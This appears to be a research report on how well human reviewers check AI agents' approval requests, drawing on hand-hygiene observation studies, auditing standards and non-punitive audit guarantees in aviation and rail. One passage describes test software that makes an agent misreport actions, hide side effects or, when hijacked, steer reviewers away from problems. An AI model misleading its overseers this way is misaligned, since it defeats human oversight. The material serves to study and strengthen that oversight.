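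In six of the twelve completed runs of this task, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three then found the right answer.

A reviewer's silence is weaker evidence than speech, because people voice only some of their thoughts. An expert who recognises a command in one second has hardly any time to comment on it. Reviewers who have to talk all day may also fall into stock phrases such as "checking the path, looks good", which they can say whether or not they have checked the path.

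It is less clear whether thinking aloud changes the decisions, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had no silent group to compare with. In the Japanese button experiment, calling alone cut errors by more than half, so speech can improve a check, at least when people name the thing they are checking. Free commentary might do the same, or it might distract. An organisation can therefore use thinking aloud in a few sessions to learn how its reviewers work, but should not treat the rate of careful reviews in those sessions as typical.

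### Replaying the recording with the reviewer

An interviewer can avoid interrupting the review by asking about it later, while watching the recording with the reviewer. The interviewer might pause it when the folder's contents appear and ask, "What were you checking here?" The video reminds the reviewer of details they would otherwise have forgotten.

Watching the video can also suggest a plausible reason that the reviewer didn't have at the time. A reviewer who sees themselves open the build folder can easily conclude that they were looking for handwritten code, even if they opened it by accident. Answers given before the video therefore deserve more weight. If the reviewer mentions handwritten code only after seeing the folder on the screen, that is weak evidence that they were looking for it.

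Direct evidence is lacking on how accurate such interviews are for approval requests. Tang and colleagues warn that people can misremember in interviews and that observer bias can affect later analysis of recordings. They also cite a study that retrospectively sorted 21 developers' Copilot sessions into activities. One activity was thinking about or verifying Copilot's suggestions, which is hard to confirm from a recording alone.

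Some interview questions have answers that can be checked. The interviewer can stop the video just before the folder opens and ask what the reviewer expected to find in it, or ask afterwards which file would have made them refuse. A reviewer who compared the contents with the task should be able to name one. A correct answer does not prove that they made the comparison, because a colleague who knows the project could also make a good guess. Being unable to answer minutes after the approval is fairly strong evidence that they did not compare them, but a week later it would be very weak evidence.

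### Explanations and confidence

In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, 12 participants judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct, then typed their reasons. Each participant used three different summaries of what the agent had done. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked to the evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

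The typed reasons reveal more than these percentages. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's procedure was reasonable. One explained that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The steps probably were logical, but that was a poor reason to accept the answer, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a web page. A participant who correctly rejected an answer wrote that the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child, which the task required.

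An explanation is good evidence of scrutiny only if it mentions something that would have been different had the action been harmful. "The plan made sense" would be true of many harmful actions, but "The folder contains only files from the last build" would be false if the folder held handwritten code, and an auditor can check that claim against the recording.

People can also be sincerely wrong about how carefully they looked. Several participants believed they had checked thoroughly but had missed relevant information, and some had not viewed all the screenshots offered as evidence for a single point.

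The third study compared a new display with the agent's usual one, using another 12 participants. The new display linked each requirement and assumption to the matching place in the record of the agent's work, and marked requirements as met, unknown or contradicted. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Usual display | New display |
|---|---|---|
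| Correct decisions | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy was two decisions out of 48. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that participants rejected two fewer right answers with the new display, but caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. In this sample, then, the new display made no difference to stopping the agent's mistakes.

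With so few people, the time saved could be due to chance, and the rise in misplaced confidence is only just distinguishable from chance. If the rise is real, the green check marks may be partly responsible, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest, because the display showed one whenever the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement. Either way, a company that judged the new display by asking reviewers how sure they were would have concluded that it improved their work.

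Having to give a reason may improve a review if the reviewer realises while writing that they have none. This study cannot show whether it does, because all the participants gave reasons, and only after deciding. In daily use, reviewers can easily copy written reasons from one request to the next or have an AI model write them.

### Typing a prediction before approving

A reviewer can instead predict what an action will do, so that the outcome can prove them wrong. In *Stop Pressing 1*, a poster at the 2026 DEF CON security conference, Sabri proposes a test in which the person types a plain-language prediction before approving an action. Sabri scores the prediction against what the agent does, rather than against the agent's own description, so someone who repeats a misleading summary will score badly.

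Sabri's open-source software makes an agent misbehave in repeatable ways, such as changing a hidden parameter, replacing one action with another or leaving a side effect out of its summary. The design compares ordinary confirmation with predictions that people write unaided and with check questions that the agent generates. The project also tests whether a hijacked agent writes questions that steer the reviewer away from the problem. It counts how often people object to harmless requests, because otherwise someone who objected to everything would get a perfect score. The abstract describes this design but reports no results.

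If a reviewer wrongly predicted what an action would do, that would be strong evidence that they did not understand it. Someone who writes "deletes the build folder" when the command deletes the whole project did not know enough to check it properly. A correct prediction is weaker evidence that the reviewer checked the action, because they may know which folder will be deleted without having considered whether it should be.

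Vague predictions are a practical problem. For `python3 setup.py`, a reviewer could write "runs the setup script", which is true whatever the script does. A useful prediction would need to cover something that depends on the script's contents, such as which files will change or whether it will use the network. A reviewer can also copy the agent's summary and be right every time on harmless requests, so only requests with false summaries can expose the copying.

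Having to type predictions changes the review. It delays every approval and may force reviewers to open files they would otherwise have ignored. That is welcome if the company intends to keep the requirement. If it wants to know how its reviewers normally behave, it could require predictions on a small random sample of requests and show the prediction box only after the reviewer clicks "approve", while the software holds the action. The reviewer would then have to rely on what they had already learned.

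## How being watched changes the review

Even a silent observer can change how someone reviews an AI agent's actions. Reactivity is the change in people's behaviour when they know someone is watching them. It is often called the Hawthorne effect, after an American factory where researchers studied workers in the 1920s and 1930s. If reviewers open more files when somebody sits beside them, an audit will overstate how careful they usually are.

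An observed rate can also be too high because the observer makes a mistake, such as marking an unopened file as opened. The reviewer then behaved as usual, and only the record is wrong. A third possible cause of a higher rate is feedback. Reviewers who hear the results of an audit may go on opening more files after the observers have left, which means their normal behaviour has improved. To tell the three causes apart, a company needs a measurement that continues when no observer is there.

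### Hand hygiene with and without an observer

Hospitals have such measurements for hand hygiene. Staff are supposed to clean their hands at defined moments, such as before touching a patient, and compliance is the share of these moments at which they do. Both observers and electronic sensors can count these moments.

*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* (Casaroto, Generoso and colleagues, 2022) studied two rooms of an intensive care unit in São Paulo. Human observers recorded compliance of 56.3% in the first phase and 64.7% in the second. During the second phase, an infrared camera and counters on the dispensers also monitored the rooms around the clock. When no observer was present, these devices recorded compliance of 40.3% (10,642 of 26,421 opportunities).

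The same sensors recorded 70.6% while an observer was in the room. Because the sensors made both measurements, human error cannot explain the 30-point difference. The observers recorded 64.7% for the same periods, and that smaller gap is a measurement error by either the sensors or the observers. However, the observers came for at most 15 minutes a day, while the sensors also covered nights and quiet hours, so part of the 30-point difference may reflect the time of day.

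A German study avoided this problem by comparing the same hours on different days. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, had a trained student openly watch two rooms of an intensive care unit from 6:30 to 9:00 on ten mornings. Wi-Fi-connected dispensers recorded every use. Staff cleaned their hands 3.9 times per patient per hour on observed mornings and 2.6 times in the same rooms on other weekdays. The rate in adjacent rooms during the observations was 3.1, so staff there may have reacted a little too. The rate returned to its usual level as soon as the student left.

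The student recorded 70% compliance, and Rahe and colleagues estimate that the unobserved rate was about 53%. But their counts fell by a third, from 3.9 to 2.6, and the same proportional fall in compliance would put the unobserved rate at about 47%.

### Open and hidden observers

*Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compared open and hidden observers at a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. The 38 open observers were mostly nurses. The 93 hidden observers were mostly medical students on placement, who memorised what they saw as short codes and wrote them down later. Both groups had nearly identical training. Where possible, the researchers paired each openly observed occasion with a hidden one from the same department, occupation, location and shift, which gave 3,047 pairs. Hand hygiene compliance was 78% under open observation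 and 55% under hidden observation.

The gap between open and hidden observation was larger for nurses than for doctors, which reversed their ranking. Open observers recorded compliance of 84% for nurses and 68% for doctors, while hidden observers recorded 54% and 57%. An organisation that ranked its teams by openly observed rates could retrain the wrong one, and subtracting the same amount from every team's rate would not correct the ranking. The hidden rates may be somewhat too low, because the students earned $0.30 for each occasion they reported and may have preferred busy periods, when compliance tends to be worse.

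Observer error was probably large at another Taiwanese hospital. *Compliance of Health Care Workers with Hand Hygiene Practices* (Pan, Tien and colleagues, 2013) reports 23,333 observations from three groups of observers. Hidden medical students recorded compliance of 44.1%, infection control nurses recorded 74.4%, and "ambassadors" observing their own wards recorded 94.1%. Staff knew that the nurses and ambassadors were watching, so reactivity alone is unlikely to explain the 20-point gap between those two groups. Pan and colleagues blame peer pressure and the ambassadors' other duties.

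The students mostly watched doctors and the infection control nurses mostly watched nurses, but the students recorded lower rates for every occupation. The students had also averaged 100 out of 100 on a test of observation skills, against 70 and 72 for the other two groups, so some of the open observers' errors may have been honest mistakes. There is a similar reason not to let people observe their own team in an audit of approvals.

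### What makes the effect larger

According to *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* (Tartari, Bellissimo-Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024), the effect of being observed depends on how many opportunities there are to observe, how low compliance normally is, and how easy it is to comply. The results from Kaohsiung fit the second factor. Open and hidden observation differed by 41 percentage points in outpatient clinics, where hidden observers recorded 24% compliance, and by 11 points in intensive care, where they recorded 69%. But an earlier study had found larger effects on wards with high compliance, and Wu and colleagues consider the question open.

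The observer's standing may also matter. In the German unit, a well-known hygiene specialist had recorded compliance of 80% to 85% over the years, while the student recorded 70%. Long visits can also inflate the measured rate. Casaroto and colleagues cite a study in which compliance rose during the first ten minutes of a visit and levelled off at 95% when auditors stayed longer than 15 minutes.

Opening a file before approving a command takes one click, but many reviewers seem to skip it, so being watched could easily make them do it much more often. They would probably open more files with a head of security at the next desk than with a colleague from a neighbouring team.

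### Whether feedback lasts

In Pan and colleagues' study, students who secretly observed hand hygiene found very poor compliance among nurses in the first three months, and the hospital reported these results to the wards. The students then recorded better compliance by nurses. Being watched is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the nurses did not know who was observing them. However, doctors did not improve, other staff got worse, and the hospital's consumption of hand rub did not change significantly.

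Tartari and colleagues describe an electronic system that told staff how they were doing and raised compliance by up to 104.5%, but compliance fell to its earlier level or below when the feedback stopped. A company that wants its reviewers to keep opening files should therefore expect to keep telling them how often they do.

### The observed rate as an upper bound

Even an audit distorted by reactivity can be informative. Suppose observers find that reviewers open an unfamiliar script in 30% of cases before approving it. The company could reason as follows:

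1. Being watched never makes reviewers open fewer scripts.
2. Reviewers therefore open scripts at least as often when watched as at other times.
3. The normal rate is therefore at most 30%.

If this is right, a low observed rate is reliable evidence, but an observed rate of 90% is compatible with almost any unobserved rate. Auditors accept a similar asymmetry. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing companies' internal controls, notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it works.

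The first premise is well supported for hand hygiene. Wu and colleagues compared staff by department, occupation, shift and location, and no group had lower compliance under open observation. The results are group averages, so some individuals may still have complied less.

Judging a command is harder than cleaning one's hands, so it is less certain that being watched improves it. A watched reviewer might approve quickly to avoid looking slow, or hold back a question that would reveal they don't know what an option does. Someone who scrolls through a file to look thorough may pay less attention to what it contains. The observer would then record more checking even though the reviewer was scrutinizing less. Observed behavior is therefore a more trustworthy upper bound for how often reviewers open files than for how closely they scrutinize them.

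The bound also assumes that the observer misses nothing and that the observed sessions are typical. If reviewers handled mostly familiar scripts that day, they might open more on another day. A small sample also weakens the bound. If the 30% came from 6 approvals out of 20, the 95% confidence interval would extend from 12% to 54%, and the company could only say that the normal rate was probably no higher than 54%.

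### Improving what seems to be judged

People who know they are being evaluated seem to improve mainly what they think is being judged. Anthropic's 1,053 testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and still approved most of the dangerous commands. They had joined a coding study and may have concentrated on their code. But the experiment had no unwatched group, which might have refused even fewer dangerous commands.

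Data from the German dispensers give some support to the idea. Staff cleaned their hands more often when the student was there, but used about the same amount each time, 2.91 ml compared with 2.81 ml. The student was recording whether they cleaned their hands, not how much they used. Another explanation, from Rahe and colleagues, is that using the right amount had become a habit that took no extra time. The amounts were also already close to the recommended 3 ml, which left little to improve.

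The Brazilian results seem to contradict this. The observers were off-duty doctors in uniform, who told anyone who asked that they were looking for problems to correct. As far as the observers knew, the staff never learned that the subject was hand hygiene, yet compliance was 30 points higher when observers were present. But hospital staff constantly hear about hand hygiene and may assume that any observer is watching for it. Reviewers could just as easily guess what was being studied if an observer picked up a pen every time an agent asked for permission.

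If people improve what they expect to be judged on, an audit may mostly improve the behaviors listed on its form. Tartari and colleagues describe a study at a Swiss hospital where staff cleaned their hands on 93.2% of occasions but followed the full six-step technique on only 8.5%. Reviewers could similarly open far more files than they read.

### Ways to reduce reactivity

One remedy is to observe people repeatedly until they get used to it. Tartari and colleagues mention unpublished data suggesting this may happen after the third observation. In the German unit, however, the average effect over ten sessions was still large. Observers also have to spend a lot of time on these early sessions before they collect any useful data.

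*SHEA/IDSA/APIC Practice Recommendation* (Glowicz, Landon and colleagues, 2023), American guidance for hospitals, suggests frequent, unannounced visits of 1 to 15 minutes by observers whom the staff do not know. Unannounced visits stop people from preparing, but the German staff changed their behaviour as soon as observation began. A person reviewing agent actions may also receive no requests in 15 minutes. Randomly sampling recorded sessions is more practical for this work. Reviewers may still react to being recorded, but they cannot be careful only with the approvals that someone will examine, because they do not know which ones those are.

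A company can also hide exactly what it is observing, for example by telling reviewers only that it is studying how people work with agents and not showing them the form. The Brazilian study suggests that this may achieve little when people can guess the focus. The secret also lasts only until reviewers get their first feedback, and those who feel deceived may cooperate less next time. A credible promise not to punish anyone might reduce reactivity with less damage to trust.

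Hiding the observers may not solve the problem, because they are hard to keep hidden. Livorsi, Goedken and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, spoke to 108 staff at ten American veterans' hospitals that tried to conceal their observers. Some staff called the observers "spies". At one hospital, staff recognised the student observers after about a month. At another, a nurse would warn colleagues that observers had arrived.

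People may still change their behavior when they don't know they are being observed. Wu and colleagues point out that results from open observation look more inflated when compared with electronic monitoring than with hidden observers. They suggest that people behave better whenever anyone is nearby. Where the law allows it, an observer could avoid this effect by secretly following a reviewer's screen from another room.

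### Comparing observed and unobserved sessions

A company can measure reactivity instead of trying to prevent it by comparing observed and unobserved sessions in the interaction log, which records both in the same way. The log has to show which files reviewers opened, so the company may need records from the code editor as well as from the agent.

In this invented example, a company randomly picks one day in five for each reviewer and has an observer follow their screen that day. It then counts requests to run a script the reviewer had not seen before.

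| | Observed days | Other days |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to run an unfamiliar script | 200 | 800 |
| Script opened before the answer, according to the log | 120 (60%) | 280 (35%) |
| Script opened before the answer, according to the observer | 130 (65%) | no observer |

The estimate of reactivity is 25 percentage points, the difference between 60% and 35%. It excludes the observer's 65% because the observer and the log count slightly different things; the observer may have counted previews that the log missed. If the company had compared the observer's 65% with the log's 35%, it would have mistaken 5 points of measurement difference for reactivity.

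The standard error of the difference is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 800), or about 0.039, so the 95% confidence interval is about 17 to 33 points. The real uncertainty is greater, because the formula is for independent approvals and one person's approvals tend to be similar.

The company can now correct the observer's figure of 65%. Subtracting 25 points gives 40%, and reducing it in the same proportion as the log's figures (35/60) gives 38%. So reviewers probably open about two in five unfamiliar scripts on a normal day.

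The company should choose observation days at random, because observers who chose their own might prefer busy days, when reviewers are more hurried. If several reviewers share a room, the company should randomly choose whole days for the entire room, since people at neighbouring desks may also react to the observer.

The comparison corrects only for behaviour that the log records. Reading to the end of a file or questioning the agent may not change by the same 25 points, since the German staff cleaned their hands more often but didn't use more disinfectant each time. Reviewers who know about the log may also behave differently on all days, which the comparison cannot detect. Seeded tests on observed and unobserved days would show whether watched reviewers refuse more harmful requests. They would also test whether the premise of the upper bound holds for judgement, on which the hospital studies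 provide little evidence.

### What auditing standards say about observation

Financial auditors also watch people work, for example when a company's staff count its stock. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, states that evidence from observation covers only the moment of observation and that being observed may affect how people do the work. The British FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500* (2025) gives the same two limits. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board is revising the international standard on audit evidence. Its *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised)* (2026) is open for comment until 15 December 2026, and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final version for the last quarter of 2027.

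AS 2201 ranks tests of a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking people, observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again independently. This ranking only partly suits approval requests. An expert who re-examined approved commands could identify the ones the reviewer should have refused, but re-examining a harmless command would not show whether the reviewer had looked at it. Inspection is little help when approvals leave no documents, which the PCAOB recognises is the case for some other controls.

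AS 1105 also says that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. Five hundred openly observed approvals would give a more precise figure than fifty, but reactivity could inflate both figures equally. The FRC standard says that consistent evidence from different sources ordinarily gives more assurance than each item does alone. A company would therefore usually learn more by spending part of its observation budget on log comparisons and seeded tests than by watching more sessions in the same way.

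## Promising that observations will not be punished

Reviewers who could lose a bonus or their job over a careless approval have a reason to act more carefully than usual while being observed. A non-punitive guarantee is meant to remove that reason by promising, in binding terms, that nobody will use what an observer sees to discipline or rate the person observed. In practice it combines several promises, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

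| Part | What the company promises | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | nobody writes down whose approvals the observer watched | colleagues recognise the person from the details |
| Confidentiality | people who know the name will not pass it on | a court orders them to |
| Right to refuse | reviewers can decline without giving a reason | a refusal looks suspicious |
| Immunity from discipline | the observation will not count against the reviewer | a manager uses it as a tip and looks for other evidence |
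| Independent control of the data | someone outside management keeps the forms and recordings | management has its own copy or can demand one |

The main part of the guarantee is the promise that reviewers will not be punished for what observers record. Its other terms mostly make that promise believable. For example, a reviewer who doubts a manager's word may still trust a form that has no name on it.

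### Whether fear spoils the data

The argument for a guarantee runs as follows:

1. Reviewers who fear punishment stage careful reviews while someone is watching.
2. Staged reviews do not show how people normally work.
3. A company that wants to know how its reviewers normally work therefore has to remove the fear.

The evidence for the first premise is mostly practical experience. Klinect and colleagues, who developed the cockpit audit, warn that pilots who feel threatened may "fake good performance". The FAA, which promotes similar audits for mechanics and ground crews, considers it natural for people to "work to the rules" in front of an auditor, but says they soon return to their usual habits when the observer is a colleague.

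Cockpit observations suggest that promising not to punish people helps. According to Werfelman, observers recorded at least one deliberate departure from procedure on 49% of audited flights, and some crews openly discussed breaking the rules in front of them. Pilots who expected punishment would be unlikely to do that. But there was no comparison group of crews without the promise, so it is unclear how much of this openness was due to it.

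People also change their behaviour under observation for reasons other than fear. The German hospital staff cleaned their hands more often in front of a student, who had little power to punish them. Reviewers may want to look competent even when being observed has no consequences for them, and a promise not to punish them cannot remove that wish.

The second premise is too strong if it means that staged reviews are useless. A company learns something alarming if its reviewers open only 30% of unfamiliar scripts even when frightened. And if the observation never stops, the careful behaviour it produces may become normal. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Image and Audio Recording Devices for Passenger Trains* (2023) relies on this effect. The rule requires American passenger railroads to have cameras in the cabs of their leading locomotives by October 2027, and the agency expects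 most of the benefit to come from crews knowing that a supervisor might watch. It searched the research literature but could not settle on a figure for this benefit.

Permanent monitoring would probably make reviewers open more files without making them think harder about the contents. It also discourages them from explaining why they skip checks, and interviewers need honest answers to questions like "What would have made you refuse?" The argument for promising not to punish reviewers is therefore stronger when a company wants to find out why reviews fail than when it only wants to deter visible shortcuts.

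### How the cockpit audit keeps its promise

Observers in the cockpit leave names, dates and flight numbers off the form. The airline gets results for a fleet or the whole company and the written account of each flight, but it does not learn who observed which flight. The accounts can still contain identifying details. ICAO's example mentions the route and a first officer with one month's experience on the aircraft, and a colleague could probably work out who that was.

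If a crew declines to be observed, the observer takes another flight and asks no questions. Klinect and colleagues report that refusals are rare. They advise an airline to suspend the project immediately if there are many, because many refusals suggest that pilots do not trust it. The right to refuse can therefore show an airline that pilots doubt the guarantee before observers have recorded many flights on which crews were performing for them.

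Management and the pilots' association sign an agreement that the data will be anonymous and confidential and that nobody will use them for discipline. Every pilot receives a copy well before the first observation. The company that the developers founded refuses to run an audit without a signed agreement. The FAA tells maintenance organisations not to start until the workers' side has endorsed the project. Where pilots have no association, Klinect and colleagues suggest getting the support of a representative group. A software company without a union could ask its reviewers to elect someone to negotiate and sign for them.

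The completed forms go to a neutral organisation outside the airline or, if the airline runs its own audit, to one person whom management and the union appoint together. In Delta's first audit, all the data went directly to the University of Texas. Klinect and colleagues also recommend asking pilots in the crew room at random, before the audit begins, whether they have heard of it and what it is for.

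In 2003, the people running an airline observation programme reported that they knew of no pilot whom an airline had disciplined over anything seen in more than 2,200 observed flights. An airline could have punished someone under a pretext without telling them. But the observation forms had no names on them and were stored outside the airline, which made it hard for a manager to use them against a pilot. The record is believable because pilots' protection depended little on trusting the airlines.

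### Promises about recordings

A session recording is much harder to make anonymous than a form. It may contain the reviewer's voice, user name and messages, so the promise not to punish has to depend on rules about who may watch it and how they may use it. Pilots and train crews have argued with employers and regulators over such rules for decades.

When American regulators first proposed cockpit voice recorders in 1963, the pilots' union ALPA worried that employers would use them to discipline pilots. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), which extends the recording time in new aircraft from 2 hours to 25, drew similar objections. Pilots and their unions feared punishment for remarks on unrelated flights, and some warned that crews would censor themselves and communicate less. The FAA answered that its own regulations forbid it to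 use the recordings for fines or action against a pilot's licence. It added that it has no authority over what an airline does with a recorder after getting it back.

That answer covers the regulator but not the employer, whom many pilots have more reason to fear. The international pilots' federation IFALPA says airline staff have listened to crews' conversations for internal purposes. A guarantee for approval recordings has the same gap if it binds only the audit team and the IT department keeps a second copy.

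In the United States, Congress prohibited passenger railroads from using locomotive cab recordings to "retaliate" against employees. The rail union SMART interpreted "retaliate" to include discipline for violations found on video. The Federal Railroad Administration disagreed, because one purpose of the cameras was to catch violations such as phone use. Its rule does require railroads that check recordings for violations to select employees at random and finish each check within 72 hours of the end of the shift, so a supervisor cannot search weeks of video for a mistake by someone they dislike. But an employee selected at random can still be punished, and the rule does not apply to freight railroads.

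Canada came closer to a guarantee after a similar argument. Vantuono, in *CP urges TSB to do more with LVVR*, reports that the head of the country's Transportation Safety Board wanted railways to use cab recordings to find risks before accidents, but in a "non-punitive" safety system. Canadian Pacific, one of the country's two largest railways, also wanted to use recordings for prevention. According to Canadian Manufacturing's *Privacy battle brewing over use of voice, video recorders* (2016), it compared a ban on such use to giving the police radar guns but forbidding speeding tickets, which suggests the railway was also considering discipline.

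The resulting rules, in Canada Gazette's *Locomotive Voice and Video Recorder Regulations* (2020), are a compromise:

- For routine safety checks, a random number generator picks one day a month, the locomotives and the starting times, and the company may download only 30 minutes from each starting time.
- Nobody who directly manages train crews may watch these samples.
- The company must erase them within 30 days, unless it is acting on a threat to safety.
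- It may act on only seven kinds of threat, including using a phone, lying down to sleep and drinking on duty.
- Every month, crews can see a report of who opened or downloaded which recordings and when.
- A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to C$250,000.

These rules let crews check the limits, although they do not give crews immunity. Reviewers of agent actions could similarly use the monthly access report to check whether their manager had been watching.

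Hospitals that record operations are the most encouraging example, though the evidence is thin. MIT Technology Review's *What using artificial intelligence to help monitor surgery can teach us* describes "black boxes" that record operating rooms, which many doctors and nurses boycotted. At one hospital, people turned the cameras round or unplugged them, and surgeons took up to six months to get used to them. Trust grew once staff understood the safeguards.

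An article by Taylor reports that the founder of the company behind one such system says it removes identities from the data and deletes video after 30 days. As of early 2024, no one was known to have requested or used the data in court. The founder has a product to sell, and the lack of known cases is weak evidence because the technology is young. Still, deleting video after 30 days protects people more than a policy on who may watch it, because the video cannot be misused after that.

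### A team of five

Leaving names off the form does little to hide reviewers' identities when five people handle all the approvals. If the audit finds that one reviewer approved every script without opening it, the manager can probably guess who it was. Even in a large company, someone with the interaction log can use the time of each request on the approval form to find the reviewer's account.

An independent data holder can do the matching and then delete the times and account names. The company can also combine results from several teams, or report on requests rather than people, for example "reviewers opened 40% of unfamiliar scripts". The FAA says its audits can work in small operations where the observers belong to the crew. In such a team, everyone will know who was watched, so the guarantee has to depend on immunity rather than anonymity.

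Refusals are a bigger problem too. Suppose all five reviewers handle the same number of requests, one declines to be observed, and the other four open 60% of unfamiliar scripts. The rate for the whole team could be anywhere from 48%, if the fifth person opens none, to 68%, if that person opens them all. The observed 60% is therefore no longer an upper bound on the team's rate, even if being watched never makes anyone less careful. Repeatedly asking the fifth person to reconsider would fill the gap in the data, but it would also break the promise.

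### An observer who sees a disaster coming

Observers sometimes have to interrupt a reviewer to prevent serious damage. Klinect and colleagues say that cockpit observers discuss at length during training when to speak up. An interruption does not break the promise of no punishment if reviewers know beforehand that observers may interrupt, and if the near miss goes unpunished like everything else observed.

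With a recording, the warning may come too late. Suppose a coder watches the previous day's recording and finds that the reviewer approved a command that sent a password to a public website. Somebody has to change the password at once. The coder can report the leak without naming the reviewer, but the security team will probably see the name in the log while it repairs the damage. The company can therefore promise to keep the recording and the observation form out of any disciplinary case, but it should not promise that nobody will find out who approved the command.

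### Deliberate disregard of the rules

The promise not to punish should cover deliberate violations as well as honest mistakes, because deliberate violations are among the most useful things an audit can find. According to Werfelman, crews made an average of 2.1 unintentional errors on flights without deliberate violations and 7.5 on flights with two or more. The number of outside difficulties was about the same, so harder flights are not an obvious explanation, although a strict observer may record more violations and more errors. If the guarantee had excluded deliberate violations, crews would have had good reason to hide them.

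A reviewer may deliberately break the rule that scripts must be opened before approval, because following it takes ten minutes each time and the deadline doesn't allow for that. The company needs to hear about this. But no company could sensibly promise to protect someone who knowingly lets an agent send customer data to a competitor. The guarantee therefore needs some exceptions, and their wording can determine whether it is worth anything.

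In *Award on Union Motion*, Crljenica (2026), a labour arbitrator in Ontario, ruled on such a case. The car parts manufacturer Autoliv and the union Unifor had agreed in a letter that the company would not use its cameras to monitor productivity or performance, or to discipline anyone for these. The letter allowed the company to use recordings for "safety events, theft, property damage, and misconduct". A lift-truck driver spilled the contents of a barrel and hit a traffic mirror and, the arbitrator was told, reported both incidents himself. The company then viewed the recording of the whole day, concluded that he had taken far too long on his breaks, and dismissed him.

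The union argued that the company should have looked only at the two incidents. Crljenica found no such limit in the letter and allowed the video as evidence. He had not yet heard the merits of the case, so the driver may still win. But colleagues who hear about it may well hesitate to report the next spill. "Misconduct" is so broad that a company can apply it to nearly any lapse, including a careless approval.

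Crljenica also describes a case in which another arbitrator enforced the employer's promise. Canadian Pacific had told employees at a rail yard that it would review footage from its new cameras only to investigate theft or break-ins. When it later relied on video for discipline, the arbitrator excluded the evidence because the company had given a specific undertaking. A guarantee for reviewers should therefore list its exceptions as particular acts, such as sabotage or helping someone steal data, and state that approving a request without reading it is not one of them.

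### A recording that a court demands

A company's promise not to punish people for what it observes does not limit a court's powers. In June 1995, an Ansett New Zealand aircraft crashed near Palmerston North, and the police wanted the cockpit voice recording for a possible prosecution. The accident investigators refused to hand it over, citing an international convention that protects such recordings. In 1997 the Court of Appeal found that these provisions were not part of New Zealand law, according to Scoop's *International Pilot Union Welcome NZ Cockpit Move*. The police then obtained the recording with a search warrant, and prosecutors relied partly on it to charge the captain with manslaughter.

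FlightGlobal reported at the time that some international pilots had announced they would switch off their recorders in New Zealand airspace. In 1999, New Zealand prohibited using flight recorders in criminal or civil proceedings against pilots, and the captain was later acquitted, according to the case summary *DH8A, Ansett, Palmerston North NZ, 1995*. The District Court of New Zealand (2019) still had to consider whether this law also covered other video and audio recordings from an aircraft.

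Recordings of people approving agent actions are unlikely to have any comparable protection. An honest guarantee would say that the company will hand over recordings only when the law compels it to, and will tell the reviewer when it does so if the law allows. The company can also keep less data. An observation form without names, or a count of opened files, is of little use to a prosecutor, and the company can delete the video once the coders have finished with it. It has to set the deletion date in advance, because destroying a recording after a court has demanded it may be a crime.

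### Proving that individual reviewers are competent

Some organisations have to show that particular people are fit to oversee an AI system. An anonymous audit cannot show this, and attaching names would turn it into an examination. Airlines use line checks to assess individual pilots and a separate, anonymous audit to assess the airline as a whole.

A company could similarly test every reviewer on a set of seeded requests, tell them that the results count, and store the results separately from the audit. Such a test can show that a person is able to recognise a harmful command, but not that they look for one during a busy working day, which is what the audit is meant to measure. The guarantee forbids the company to collect proof of an individual's everyday habits, so the company could not give a regulator that proof.

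### Learning and accountability

The case against guarantees is that careless approvals can harm other people. If a reviewer approves everything unread and an agent deletes a hospital's records, the patients will not accept that the company had known about the habit for months but had promised to do nothing. Colleagues who read requests may also resent protection for those who do not.

America's large freight railroads have made this case against the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, which protects workers from discipline when they report near-accidents. The head of their trade association, quoted in Railway Age's *AAR*, said that such protection can shift a programme's focus from preventing accidents to "employment protection". The railroads want a limit like that of aviation's reporting scheme, which grants immunity only once every five years, according to Fortune's *Railroad giants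 slam the brakes on safety hotline* (2023). Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific joined the rail scheme early but soon left. Trains' *Class I railroads must join confidential close call reporting system*, an opinion piece on the workers' side, says the two companies objected that they could not discipline people for the most common events.

The engineers' union BLET replies that the scheme only keeps companies from punishing people for reporting problems and is not a "get-out-of-jail-free" card. It cites studies in which participating railroads had about 20% fewer accidents, though railroads that choose to join may already care more about safety. Norfolk Southern, a large freight railroad, has since agreed to a trial at three locations, according to the Federal Railroad Administration.

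Limiting immunity to once every five years is a sensible compromise for reports, but the limit cannot be applied to an anonymous audit, because without names nobody can tell whether ten scripts were approved unopened by one reviewer or by ten.

The better answer to the railroads is that a guarantee only stops the company from using an observation against a reviewer. The rules still apply, and the company can punish the same conduct if it comes to light in another way. If an agent deletes a database, the company can investigate the approval from the interaction log, just as it could have without an audit. It can also discipline people who repeatedly fail seeded tests, if it announced beforehand that the tests would have consequences.

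This works only if the other evidence is gathered independently of the observations. An observer might mention to a manager that somebody's log is worth a look, and the manager could then build a case from the log alone. The company would technically have kept its promise, but reviewers would no longer believe it. A company can prevent this by forbidding anyone to use observations to decide whose logs to examine. Investigations would then have to start from an incident, a complaint, or a check that applies to everyone or to a random sample.

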